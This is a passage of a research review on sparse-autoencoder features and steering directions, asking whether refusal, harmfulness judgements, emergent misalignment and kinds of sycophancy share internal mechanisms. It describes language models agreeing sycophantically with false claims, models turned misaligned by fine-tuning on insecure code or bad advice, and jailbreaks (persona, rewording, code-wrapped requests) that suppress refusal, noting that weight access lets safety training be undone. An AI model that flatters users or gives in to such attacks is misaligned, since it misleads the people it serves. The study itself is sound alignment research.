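Neither the reconstruction term nor the sparsity penalty in the autoencoder's loss requires a feature to match a concept that the model uses. Suppose x = (3, 4). Features along (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuild it exactly with activations of 3 and 4, at a penalty of 7λ. A single feature along (0.6, 0.8) also rebuilds it exactly, with an activation of 5 and a penalty of 5λ. If two concepts often occur together in this proportion, the penalty favours the combined feature, even if later layers use the concepts separately.

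### Three ways to share a feature

Two behaviours may share a feature only in that it is active in both. This is the weakest sense of sharing, because an active feature need not affect either behaviour. Vetter and colleagues examined the 200 features whose activations rose or fell most after misalignment training. Most seemed unrelated to alignment and responded to particular tokens or to the structure of the prompt or conversation.

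A feature may also have a large attribution in both behaviours. Attribution estimates a feature's contribution to an output from its activation and a gradient, as do the connection scores used to build circuits. The gradient takes the later layers into account, but the estimate is linear and can be wrong for large changes to the activation.

Two behaviours share a feature in the strongest sense when steering along the feature, or ablating it, changes both. This is causal evidence, although all the alternative explanations for steering side effects still apply.

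### How many features would two behaviours share by chance?

Suppose each behaviour activates 200 of an SAE's 16,384 features. If the two sets were random, each of A's 200 features would be in B's set with probability 200/16,384, so the expected overlap is

200 × 200 / 16,384 ≈ 2.4

Six or more shared features would occur by chance only about 4% of the time.

Real sets aren't random, because some features are active on almost any text. If 50 such features appear in every set, two unrelated behaviours share those 50 plus an average of about 1.4 others (150 × 150 / 16,334), so the expected overlap rises from 2.4 to about 51. In general, the expected overlap is Σ pᵢqᵢ, where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that feature i enters each behaviour's set. A few features with high probabilities can account for most of this sum.

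The definition of "active" matters just as much. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) studied SAEs of this size that keep 64 features active on each token. The features that recurred in nearly every training run were active on an average of 0.44% of tokens. If activations were independent across tokens, a feature with this frequency would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.9956⁵⁰⁰) of being active at least once in 500 tokens. Activations cluster in particular contexts, so the true figure is lower, but a researcher who counts a feature as active after a single activation will still find a lot of overlap between unrelated behaviours.

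The baseline should therefore match activation frequency. The researcher replaces each feature in A's set with a random feature that has about the same frequency on similar text, counts how many of the replacements are in B's set, and repeats this many times. It also helps to count only features that are more active on text with the behaviour than on matched text without it.

### How the dictionary can create or hide sharing

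An SAE with too few features may merge correlated concepts. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, showed this with an SAE that had a single feature for two concepts. The concepts have orthogonal directions c₁ and c₂ of length 1. The activation is c₁ alone 20% of the time, c₁ + c₂ 5% of the time and otherwise zero. If the feature points along cos θ c₁ + sin θ c₂, then without a sparsity penalty the best reconstruction maximises

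0.20 cos²θ + 0.05 (cos θ + sin θ)²

The maximum is where tan 2θ = 0.5, so θ is about 13°. The best feature has a cosine of 0.97 with c₁ and 0.23 with c₂. The ratio is about a quarter, as in the trained SAE. Steering along this feature adds some c₂ along with c₁. If behaviour A depends on c₁ and behaviour B on c₂, steering changes both, even though the model represents the two concepts separately.

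Chanin and colleagues looked for merging in language models by adding 64 features to trained SAEs and measuring how far the old features moved along the new ones. The old features moved much farther in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, but they moved in SAEs of every size tested, even those with 65,536.

Larger SAEs can instead split one concept over several features. Leask and colleagues describe a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough if two are active for each object, but with nine features such as "blue square", only one needs to be active. A behaviour that uses "blue square" and another that uses "blue circle" then share no features, although both depend on blue. If colours and shapes are orthogonal and equally strong, the two features have a cosine of 0.5, so comparing their directions shows an overlap that counting shared features does not.

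A second SAE, trained on the 49,152 feature directions of a GPT-2 SAE, rebuilt each direction from about four of 2,304 more basic features. It explained 55% of the variance, so the breakdown is only approximate. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. GPT-4o-mini matched such parts to the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

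A small SAE can also lack a concept altogether, and two behaviours can't share a feature that the SAE doesn't contain. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features, 657 features of the larger one had no close counterpart in the smaller one, including a feature for the phrase "make sure".

General features can also fail to activate on inputs they seem to cover. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature in a Gemma 2 2B SAE that seemed to represent words starting with S but did not activate on "short". A feature for "short" activated instead. Its cosine with the starts-with-S direction was only 0.12, about a fifth of the general feature's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first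 letter, and that effect largely disappeared when the researchers removed the feature's starts-with-S component before ablating it.

In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific feature already contains its component. The sparsity penalty explains this. If "short" always implies "starts with S", one active feature that contains both incurs a smaller penalty than two active features. "A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE it tested. A feature for deception could have similar gaps. It might be active when a model lies about facts but inactive when it flatters, because a more specific flattery feature contains the deception component. The two behaviours would then seem separate, even though both use that component.

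Changing the size of the SAE doesn't solve both problems, because merging is worse in small SAEs and absorption is worse in large ones.

### Features from different training runs

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights. They paired the features of two SAEs to maximise similarity, once using encoder vectors and once using decoder vectors. They counted a pair as the same feature if it appeared in both pairings with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this standard, most features did not recur. With nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of an SAE's features still appeared in none of the others, and many of these had clear interpretations. So a shared feature with a convincing label may be absent from an SAE trained with a different seed.

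Later work has found more agreement in some settings. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) argues that SAEs recover the most common underlying concepts, and more of them as the SAE gets larger, so a small SAE's features should persist in larger ones. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on varying amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens.

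| Study | Model and SAE | What differed | Features with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 features | Random seed | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, about 33,000 features | Random seed | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 features | Random seed | about 75% on average |
| Peng and colleagues | Two text-embedding models, 4,096 features | SAE size, up to 131,072 | about 70%, in all five larger sizes |
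| Peng and colleagues | Two text-embedding models | Training text | 26% to 59% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, about 16,000 features | 5 million training tokens instead of 500 million | 2% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, about 16,000 features | 50 million training tokens instead of 500 million | 29% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, partly because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder vectors, a test that is easier to pass than Paulo and Belrose's rule. The percentages also depend on SAE design. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between SAEs that penalise the sum of activations than between TopK SAEs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report a consistency of 0.80 for well-designed TopK SAEs, but this is an average similarity over matched features rather than a percentage. The average would be 0.80, for example, if three-quarters of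 the features matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.2.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well without learning stable features. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, even the SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the one trained on 500 million, although only 2% of its features matched.

Peng and colleagues also respond to the splitting problem. In three hierarchies, including one of places and one of species, the SAEs with about 65,000 or 131,000 features recovered both general and specific features best. Some general features faded in SAEs of intermediate size and came back in larger ones. This is encouraging for anyone who can use a very large SAE, but both models in the study turn text into embeddings for tasks such as search. It is still an open question whether the same holds for refusal or sycophancy in a chat model.

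Gerasimov and colleagues found that masking stable features damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction much more than masking four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features responded more often to fragments of words. As a group, they spanned much the same subspace in each training run, but that subspace is too large to distinguish related behaviours from unrelated ones, because its effective rank is about 60% of the stream's dimensions. It is safer to train several SAEs and keep only the sharing that recurs across them.

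### Causal links between dissimilar features

Even when features are stable, the angle between two of them is a poor guide to whether one affects the other. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) searched Pythia-160M for cases where a residual-stream feature and a feature in the next MLP's output together predicted a residual-stream feature after that layer. They then ablated the MLP feature and counted the effect as strong if the later feature changed by at least two of its standard deviations.

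Of 262,735 such triples, 38,125 had a strong effect. In 88% of these, both earlier features had a decoder cosine below 0.7 with the later one, and in 62% both were below 0.4. A researcher who looked only for similar directions would have missed most of the links.

When the MLP feature's decoder cosine with the later feature was at least 0.7, the effect was strong 70% of the time, versus about 14% otherwise. So a high cosine is decent evidence of a direct link, but a low one is weak evidence against it.

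The 88% figure probably overstates the problem for other models. The same pair of MLP and later features can appear in many triples, so the triples aren't independent. The SAEs were also TopK, so a small change can push a feature out of the top 64 and set its activation to zero. In Gemma 3 4B, where Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples, the figure was 54%.

### A hub with few shared features

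Two behaviours can depend on the same few features even when their overall overlap is small. Mao and colleagues compared three steps of agent memory: extracting facts from a conversation (Write), deciding whether to change the stored facts (Manage) and answering from them (Read). They used transcoder features, which resemble SAE features but predict an MLP's output from its input. In Qwen3 8B, the 30 most important features for Write and the 30 for Read had only six in common (a Jaccard index of 0.11).

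Those six included a feature in layer 34 that belongs to a late-layer hub. Ablating the hub feature lowered the probability of Read's answer about 47 times as much as ablating a random feature in that layer. Copying the activations of ten hub features from a Read prompt into an unrelated Write prompt changed the model's top prediction in 185 of 200 cases. Copying from Write into Read changed it in only 20 cases, and copying other features from the same layers never changed it. The asymmetry may arise because the Read activations vary more.

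The number of shared features alone would have been misleading. Write and Read shared seven of their top 30 features in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, one more than in the 8-billion-parameter model. But in the smaller model, ablating the top features had no detectable effect on either step, and there was no hub.

The transplants show that both steps depend on the hub, but not that the hub carries the same information in each. The model never switched to the answer from the other prompt, so the copied values may only have disrupted its processing. The directions for relying on stored memories and on plain context have a cosine of 0.74 within the hub, but adding them had different effects. The memory direction changed the model's log-probability preference for the answer in the prompt over the one it already knew by −2.30 on memory prompts and +1.02 on plain-context prompts. The plain-context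 direction changed it by −0.02 and +0.32, respectively. The signs are hard to interpret, because in another test at the same strength the memory direction changed the preference by +0.10 on memory prompts.

### Persona features as the strongest positive case

The best evidence that one feature can cause varied misbehaviour comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI's study of GPT-4o. The researchers fine-tuned the model on incorrect advice in areas such as health, law and car maintenance, and separately on insecure code. They selected the 1,000 of 2.1 million SAE features whose activations rose most on 44 test questions, averaged over nine misaligned models. At this stage they had evidence only of co-activation, since training on different kinds of bad advice raised the activations of many of the same features.

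Steering narrowed the 1,000 candidate features to the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. Adding the "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

Co-activation could not have replaced this test. When Vetter and colleagues repeated the approach in four open-weight models, the size of a feature's activation shift did not correlate with its effect under steering. Only 20% of the features they hand-picked for meaning induced misalignment. In three of the models, they also steered random features from the same pool of strongly shifted ones. This produced average misalignment rates of 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the hand-picked features. These random features are a much stricter control than a random direction because training had shifted their activations too.

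A feature that can produce misalignment may not be what caused it in the fine-tuned model. In Vetter and colleagues' experiments, the features that best induced misalignment in Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B failed to remove it across all the fine-tuned versions. Subtracting a feature also differs from ablating it, because a large enough subtraction can counteract misalignment that arises elsewhere.

A single feature doesn't account for the whole pattern either. In GPT-4o, steering along the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering along a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. No fine-tuned model showed the same mix of misbehaviour as steering along any one feature. The OpenAI researchers say they have a limited understanding of how the features relate to behaviour, and suggest that explaining how the features interact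 may require circuit-level work.

It is also unclear whether the persona causes the model to write insecure code, because the main misalignment score measures answers to the 44 questions, not the security of code. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on good health advice nearly eliminated its misaligned answers, but the model remained more likely to write insecure code than one retrained on secure code. This suggests that insecure coding can persist when misaligned answers mostly disappear. A direct test would ablate the persona feature in the insecure-code model and measure both the misalignment of its answers and the security of its code.

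### Would neurons be a better unit?

Researchers turned to SAEs because individual neurons, the units inside an MLP, seemed to respond to several unrelated concepts. Two papers challenge that view. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Anthropic researchers found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

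Neurons have an advantage over SAE features for studying shared mechanisms because they are part of the model and don't depend on an SAE's size, seed or sparsity penalty. If most neurons have one main function, a neuron that affects two behaviours is also better evidence that the behaviours share a concept than it would be if neurons routinely mixed unrelated concepts.

But even if each neuron has only one job, a concept can be spread over hundreds of neurons, so two behaviours can both use it through different neurons. A lack of overlap is therefore weak evidence of separate mechanisms, as with Li and Subramani's neuron circuits. A neuron that rarely contributes two concepts at once may also contribute different concepts in different contexts. And some neurons are active on a lot of text, so the overlap still needs to be compared with a baseline that matches activation frequency.

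If two behaviours share an SAE feature, a researcher can check the result by finding the neurons that contribute most along the feature's direction and ablating them during each behaviour. If both behaviours change more than they do after ablating other, equally active neurons, the sharing is unlikely to be an artefact of the SAE's dictionary.

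## Are harmfulness, refusal and the kinds of sycophancy processed separately?

Studies of refusal and sycophancy report that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, that refusals come in distinct kinds, and that sycophantic agreement is separate from both genuine agreement and praise. In each case, researchers found directions that differ and interventions that affect one behaviour more than another. But the same results can occur when separate signals feed a common component, or when a test leaves the other behaviour no room to change.

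### Asking the model about harm

A chat model's prompt template adds a few tokens after the user's request to mark the end of the user's turn, and the model's answer begins after them. Zhao and colleagues noticed that models refused harmful requests much less often without these tokens, which suggests that the decision to refuse often forms at these tokens. They therefore compared the residual stream at the last token of the request with the residual stream at the last token of the whole prompt.

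The informative cases are harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. At the end of the request, the activations for these cases were closer to those for other requests of the same harmfulness, but at the end of the prompt they were closer to those for other requests that got the same kind of response. Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity is only about 0.1.

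The researchers point out a weakness in the clustering evidence. If the model answers a harmful request because it misjudges it as harmless, the activations at the end of the prompt could still reflect perceived harmfulness. Ordinary steering can't resolve this, because adding either direction makes the model refuse harmless requests. They needed a question for which recognising harm and refusing require different answers.

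In the reply inversion task, the model is told to answer "Certainly" if the user's request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For a request to make a cake, the unsteered model answers "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally leaves it at "No".

Models typically start complying with a word like "Certainly", while "No" resembles a refusal. The harmfulness direction therefore produces refusals in ordinary use but a compliant-sounding word here. A direction that only made refusal words more likely couldn't do both, so this is good evidence that the harmfulness direction changes how the model judges the request.

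The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret because the answer is already "No" before steering. If the direction makes the word "No" more likely, it could also raise the model's estimate of harm without visibly changing the answer. The reverse case, where the unsteered model answers "Certainly", is more informative. Zhao and colleagues show that for a request to make a bomb, steering towards refusal changes this answer to "No". If the refusal direction mainly represented harm, the answer should have stayed "Certainly".

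The refusal direction seems to favour "No" whether or not the request is harmful. In reply to a reader, Zhao and colleagues accepted that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting refusal tokens rather than a decision to decline. They also expect mixed results if the question doesn't specify the two answers, because the model may sometimes ignore the question and decline to respond.

A cleaner test would use neutral answers, such as A for harmful and B for harmless, and swap the two letters on half the prompts. A push towards refusal words would then favour neither answer, so any remaining change would be better evidence about the model's judgement.

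### Different token positions and a possible chain

The two directions come from the same contrast between harmful and harmless requests, but they are measured at different tokens, so the cosine of 0.1 compares two positions as well as two concepts. Attention heads could copy a harm signal from the request to the template tokens and write it along a new direction, which would make the cosine low even if both directions carried the same information.

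*HARC* partly checks whether position alone explains the difference by also computing harmfulness and refusal directions from the first 32 tokens of the response. At layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B, the two harmfulness directions were still aligned across positions, as were the two refusal directions, while directions for different concepts were nearly orthogonal. This makes the position explanation less likely. But at layer 12 all four directions lay close to a single axis, so harmfulness and refusal look separate only at some layers.

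The cosine between the two response directions also has an unusual chance level, about −0.5. The harmfulness direction is the average for harmful answers minus the average for harmless ones, and the refusal direction is the average for refusals minus the average for harmful answers. Because the harmful-answer average is added in one and subtracted in the other, the shared-baseline artefact lowers the cosine here instead of raising it, even if the three averages are unrelated. A value near 0 could therefore indicate a real overlap.

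Even if the harmfulness and refusal representations are fully distinct, one can still influence the other. Zhao and colleagues' results are consistent with a one-way influence, from the model's judgement of harmfulness to its refusal. The model's mistakes show only that this link sometimes fails.

Jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) show the same kind of failure. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that classifies a request by whether the model's activations resemble those for harmful or harmless requests. Using Qwen2's activations, it was 75% accurate on jailbreaks that use persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content. Evidently, Qwen2 still represented many prompts as harmful when it failed to refuse them.

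*HARC* found that successful jailbreaks that give the model a persona suppressed the refusal direction but left the harmfulness direction active. Successful attacks that reword the request suppressed the harmfulness direction and left the refusal direction active, so the refusal direction must have inputs other than the harm signal, as Reblitz-Richardson also found in OLMo-3. The model still complied with the reworded requests, so activity along the refusal direction doesn't guarantee a refusal.

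A researcher could test for a chain by steering along the harmfulness direction at the end of the request while ablating the refusal direction at all later tokens. If the refusals disappeared, harmfulness would be acting through the refusal direction. If they persisted, harmfulness would have to be causing them in another way. Zhao and colleagues suggest circuit analysis of the relationship between harmfulness and refusal as future work.

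Models that reason before they answer may have further steps. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* (2026) finds three separable directions in GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI: one for harmfulness before the reasoning starts, one for a mismatch between the prompt and the written reasoning, and one for refusal. The refusal direction separated the examples best but was unreliable for steering. Steering with the harmfulness direction changed behaviour smoothly but damaged the model's abilities at high strengths.

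### Training harmfulness and refusal to occur together

The relationship between the two directions isn't fixed. The fine-tuning method in *HARC* trains the model to activate both on every harmful request. Let p_harm be the cosine between the stream at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref the cosine between the stream at the end of the prompt and the refusal direction. For a harmful request, the loss is

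L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where m is the target level. With m = 0.5, p_harm = 0.4 and p_ref = 0.1, the loss is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. For harmless requests, a similar loss penalises any positive value of either cosine. The same method applies to the response directions, and further terms train explicit refusals and keep the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

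After training, the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions rose in the targeted layers and stayed higher in later layers. The average success rate of four jailbreaks fell from 43% to 9% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 63% to 13% in Qwen2.5 7B. The Llama model also wrongly refused 3.5% of the harmless requests in XSTest, down from 10.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered the jailbreak success rate to 16% but raised wrongful refusals to 24%.

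This shows that training can change how closely the two signals occur together, but not necessarily that it strengthens a causal link between them. The loss is a sum of two terms, so raising p_ref from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers it by 0.1 whatever the value of p_harm. The model can therefore lower the loss by learning to activate each direction independently. To measure the causal link, a researcher could steer along the harmfulness direction before and after training and compare how much the refusal signal rises.

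The training only reduced the success rate of CodeAttack, which hides the request inside a programming task, from 35% to 29% in Llama. These prompts activate neither direction much, so the training has little to amplify. Someone with access to the model's weights can also undo the training by fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples. The coupling measured in one version of a model may therefore differ in the next.

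### Kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm, for example because a request is too vague or asks for something they can't do. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* steered three models along each of its 11 refusal directions. It used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. In Gemma 2 9B, steering along any of the directions raised the refusal rate to at least 92% for both kinds of prompt.

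At such high rates, the directions' effects have little room to differ. The paper also tested weaker steering and found the same trade-off between the two rates, although directions for some non-safety refusals needed more strength. The one clear exception was Qwen's direction for incomplete requests, which left both rates at about 50% and so didn't increase refusal.

The directions had clearer effects on the wording of refusals. In Gemma, the direction for humanising requests, which treat the model as human, made every refusal cite the model's limitations, while the direction for incomplete requests made 76% of refusals express confusion. In Llama, however, the direction for humanising requests produced more refusals on safety grounds than of any other type.

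Ablation gave a different picture. In Gemma, removing any single direction stopped at most 14% of refusals of harmful prompts, but removing one direction built from a mixture of all 11 kinds stopped 81%. (The text says that removing the general safety direction made safety refusals collapse, which is hard to square with the 2% to 14% that the paper's table gives for this direction. The two results may come from different prompts.)

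A common component could explain why the mixture works so much better. Suppose each direction is

rᵢ = (c + sᵢ)/√2

where c is common to all 11 and sᵢ is specific to one kind of refusal, all of length 1 and orthogonal. Any two directions then have a cosine of 0.5, close to the typical values in the paper. If a prompt's activations contain c, ablating one direction leaves half of it in place. Averaging the 11 directions mostly cancels the specific parts, so ablating the average leaves only a twelfth of c.

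Most of the directions share the same harmless prompts, which could also produce cosines of about 0.5. But that alone would not explain why the mixed direction stops so many refusals, so whatever the directions have in common seems to affect behaviour. The paper's SAE analysis is consistent with this. It finds a small core of features that recur across the 11 kinds and many others that are specific to one or a few. These features come from the token just before the answer, so the core may be involved in producing a refusal rather than in judging requests.

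Khindkar and Povarova compared Gemma 2 9B's refusals of harmful requests with its refusals of questions about itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" The directions for the two kinds of refusal have a cosine of 0.252. The researchers ablated the 250 SAE features at layer 20 most associated with each kind of prompt, rather than removing the directions.

| Features ablated | Refusals of harmful requests | Refusals of questions about the model |
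|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful requests | 55% | 100% |
| Questions about the model | 95% | 35% |

Each ablation mainly reduced its own kind of refusal, while ablating random features had no effect. But there were only 10 to 20 test prompts of each kind, and the 35% overstates how much the model's behaviour changed. The classifier counts evasive answers as refusals, but it relies on typical refusal phrases and can miss evasions that don't use them. A language-model judge classified 40% of the responses as formal refusals, down from 65% before the ablation, and 50% as evasions, up from 35%. Only 10% were neither, up from 0%, and this increase in compliance was not statistically significant.

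Another experiment supports the idea that these directions affect wording. Khindkar and Povarova added the harmful-request direction while the model responded to questions about itself. The model still refused more than 80% of the questions, but its use of words about danger and illegality rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. With random directions of the same size, the rate was 1.1 to 2.2. The reverse intervention had a much smaller effect.

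The two studies tested different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether kinds of refusal are separate. Adding a strong vector can activate a common refusal component even if that component normally gets its input from elsewhere. Ablating features shows which signals the model was using for a particular prompt. A model would produce both results if it had separate detectors for harmful requests and for questions about itself, with both feeding a common refusal component.

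Khindkar and Povarova considered this structure but favoured two separate circuits, because the two ablations had different effects at different depths. Ablating the features for questions about the model had some effect by layer 9, while ablating those for harmful requests had almost none until a later layer. But separate detectors could also form at different depths and feed the same component. At layer 31, ablating the harmful-request features also made the model more compliant on questions about itself, as we would expect if the two paths merge late in the network. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* found that even orthogonal refusal directions can affect each other.

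### Sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues asked a similar question about sycophancy. In a typical prompt, a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks what the model thinks. Agreeing with this false claim is sycophantic, while agreeing with a user who says 6 is genuine. The researchers independently varied whether the claim was true, whether the response agreed with it and whether the response flattered the user. They kept only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when the user gave no opinion, so that agreement with a false claim couldn't be explained by ignorance.

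They used nine datasets of arithmetic and simple facts and read the activations at the end of the response. In Qwen3 30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in the early layers and about 0.07 by layer 25. The two directions became moderately similar again from layer 30 onwards. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both throughout.

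The fall from 0.99 to 0.07 looks like one agreement mechanism splitting into two, but a single agreement direction can produce it. Suppose the stream has one direction A for agreement and another, T, for truth, both of length 1 and orthogonal. Agreeing adds aA and disagreeing subtracts it, while a correct answer adds tT and an incorrect one subtracts it. If the four combinations are equally common, comparing each kind of agreement with all the other responses gives directions proportional to

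genuine agreement: aA + tT

sycophantic agreement: aA − tT

and their cosine is

(a² − t²) / (a² + t²)

The cosine is 0.99 when t is 0.07a and 0.07 when t is 0.93a. It would therefore fall this way if the model computed in its middle layers whether the answer was correct but still represented agreement along a single direction.

Steering seemed to confirm the separation. Steering Qwen3 30B towards sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the larger of the changes in the other two behaviours averaged 1.0. Steering was less selective in some other cases. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, steering genuine agreement changed it by 7.6 points and another behaviour by 2.2.

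But the baseline rates make the result for the two kinds of agreement hard to interpret. Before steering, the model agreed with nearly every true claim and almost no false ones, because the researchers kept only questions it could answer. Half the claims were true, so genuine agreement started at its maximum of about 50%, and sycophantic agreement near 0%. The researchers therefore steered towards sycophantic agreement but against genuine agreement.

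Genuine agreement is already at its ceiling before steering, and sycophantic agreement is at its floor. If the model had a single control for agreement, turning it up could therefore raise only sycophantic agreement, and turning it down could lower only genuine agreement. This is exactly the pattern that Vennemeyer and colleagues interpret as causal separation. Repeating the test in other models or at other steering strengths doesn't rule out a single control if the baseline is the same.

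They also steered after removing the directions for the other two behaviours, and the effects were still selective. But this test has the same floor and ceiling. Also, if the two agreement directions are aA + tT and aA − tT, with a and t about equal, they are already nearly orthogonal, so removing one barely changes the other.

### Harder questions with room to move

A better test comes from a set of questions based on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. Vennemeyer and colleagues didn't filter these questions by what the model knew. Before steering, Qwen3 30B's rate of agreement with false claims was 49.8%, and its rate of agreement with true claims was 6.2%. Both could therefore fall, and agreement with false claims could also rise freely. An appendix gives the changes for steering in both directions at layer 46, in percentage points:

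| Steering | Agreement with false claims | Agreement with true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Towards sycophantic agreement | +2.9 | +0.1 |
| Against sycophantic agreement | −4.5 | −0.2 |
| Towards genuine agreement | +0.9 | +2.9 |
| Against genuine agreement | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Towards praise | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| Against praise | +0.2 | 0.0 |

The paper summarises these results as selectivities of 4.5 for sycophantic agreement and 2.9 for genuine agreement. It defines selectivity as the target effect divided by the largest side effect, but counts any side effect below one point as one point. All the side effects in the table are below one point, so 4.5 and 2.9 are the largest target effects, not ratios of target effect to side effect. The actual ratios range from about 3 to 29, though the highest ones depend on changes in only a few of the 2,451 responses.

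These results are evidence against a single mechanism for sycophantic and genuine agreement. Steering towards genuine agreement raised agreement with true claims about three times as much as agreement with false ones. Steering along the sycophancy direction raised agreement with false claims by 2.9 points and agreement with true claims by only 0.1. If it acted on the same mechanism, agreement with true claims should have risen by about nine points. A shortage of true claims in the data can't fully explain this, because steering towards genuine agreement raised the same rate to 9.1%.

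However, the account with one agreement direction and one truth direction is still possible. Steering along aA − tT makes the model more agreeable and less truthful. Both changes increase agreement with false claims, but they have opposite effects on agreement with true claims, which can cancel. Steering along aA + tT increases agreement with true claims, and its effects on agreement with false claims can cancel. The two kinds of agreement can therefore change independently even though both depend on A.

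The two accounts have similar practical consequences for someone who wants to reduce sycophancy without making the model disagree with true claims, but they differ on whether the behaviours share a mechanism. To distinguish them, a researcher could build a factorial agreement direction that averages over correct and incorrect answers, ablate it in the later layers, and check whether both kinds of agreement become less frequent. The test would need questions on which neither kind is already at its minimum.

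Vennemeyer and colleagues also tested longer conversations from SYCON-Bench, in which the user keeps pressing a false assumption. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for steering towards genuine agreement. But the two had similar effects on the number of times the model changed its position (+0.14 and +0.10). This benchmark contains no true claims for the model to agree with, so it can't show whether the sycophancy direction leaves genuine agreement intact.

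The evidence that praise is separate from agreement is stronger. The cosine between the two directions is low at every depth, and steering praise in either direction hardly changed agreement with false claims on TruthfulQA, even though it had plenty of room to change. The main weakness is how the researchers measured praise. They had the model complete "you are …" with a single adjective and classified the result, which may not capture flattery in ordinary answers. Neither of the two external benchmarks tests praise directly.

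### Modes of sycophancy

Similar agreeing text might also come from different sources. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) compared three proposed modes of sycophancy: agreeing out of warmth, to win approval and to avoid conflict. They used system prompts to give Gemma 2 9B a persona for each mode and a neutral persona, and ran all four on the same 948 situations. For each situation, they then subtracted the neutral persona's activations from those of each sycophantic persona.

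A language-model judge that saw only the text identified the condition 57.8% of the time. Linear probes on the activations distinguished the modes perfectly from layer 14 onwards, but the activations could have carried information from the system prompts. When the researchers removed the personas and relied on the situations to bring out each mode, probes still reached 96.7% at layer 18. As Jain and colleagues acknowledge, the situations for each mode may use different words, so the probes could have been detecting wording instead of the mode.

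Transfer between the two settings is better evidence, because only one of them includes the system prompts. After the researchers corrected for a general shift between the settings, transfer accuracy reached 81.7% at layer 22, against about 33% by chance. The modes therefore seem to have something in common across the two settings, though that still doesn't show how the model uses it.

The attention heads were much less distinct than the activations. Of the 96 heads the researchers tested, 26 mattered more for agreement out of warmth than for the other two modes, but none was specific to either of those two. The abstract describes the circuitry as distinct, but the detailed results describe a largely shared set of heads. Different directions can depend on much the same components, as with the refusal vectors that Cheng and colleagues traced.

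Some of the similarity comes from the design. All three modes include flexibility, a willingness to accommodate other people, and Jain and colleagues subtract the same neutral baseline from all three sets of activations. The strong common direction they found may partly reflect these choices.

Jain and colleagues' interventions also gave mixed results. Adding eight directions for a mode to the neutral activations reproduced 98% of the shift for seeking approval and 86% for warmth, but only 40% for avoiding conflict. Removing the directions from a sycophantic run had less than 7% of the effect of zeroing the whole layer, after subtracting the effect of removing random directions. They conclude that the model represents each mode redundantly.

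That comparison makes the effect look small, because zeroing a layer can disrupt almost everything the model does. A complete change from flattery to neutral advice might be a small fraction of that disruption. Comparing the effect with the difference between the sycophantic and neutral runs would be more informative. Jain and colleagues plan to test whether steering can turn one mode into another, which would show whether later layers use the differences the probes detect.

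## What evidence would establish that two behaviours are coupled?

To show that two behaviours are coupled, a researcher has to name a component or subspace and demonstrate that both depend on it. A probe or a direction can show only that the model distinguishes the behaviours. The claim that sycophancy and lying are related becomes testable when it specifies, for example, that certain attention heads signal that a statement is false, and that the model uses this signal both to judge statements and to resist users who assert false ones.

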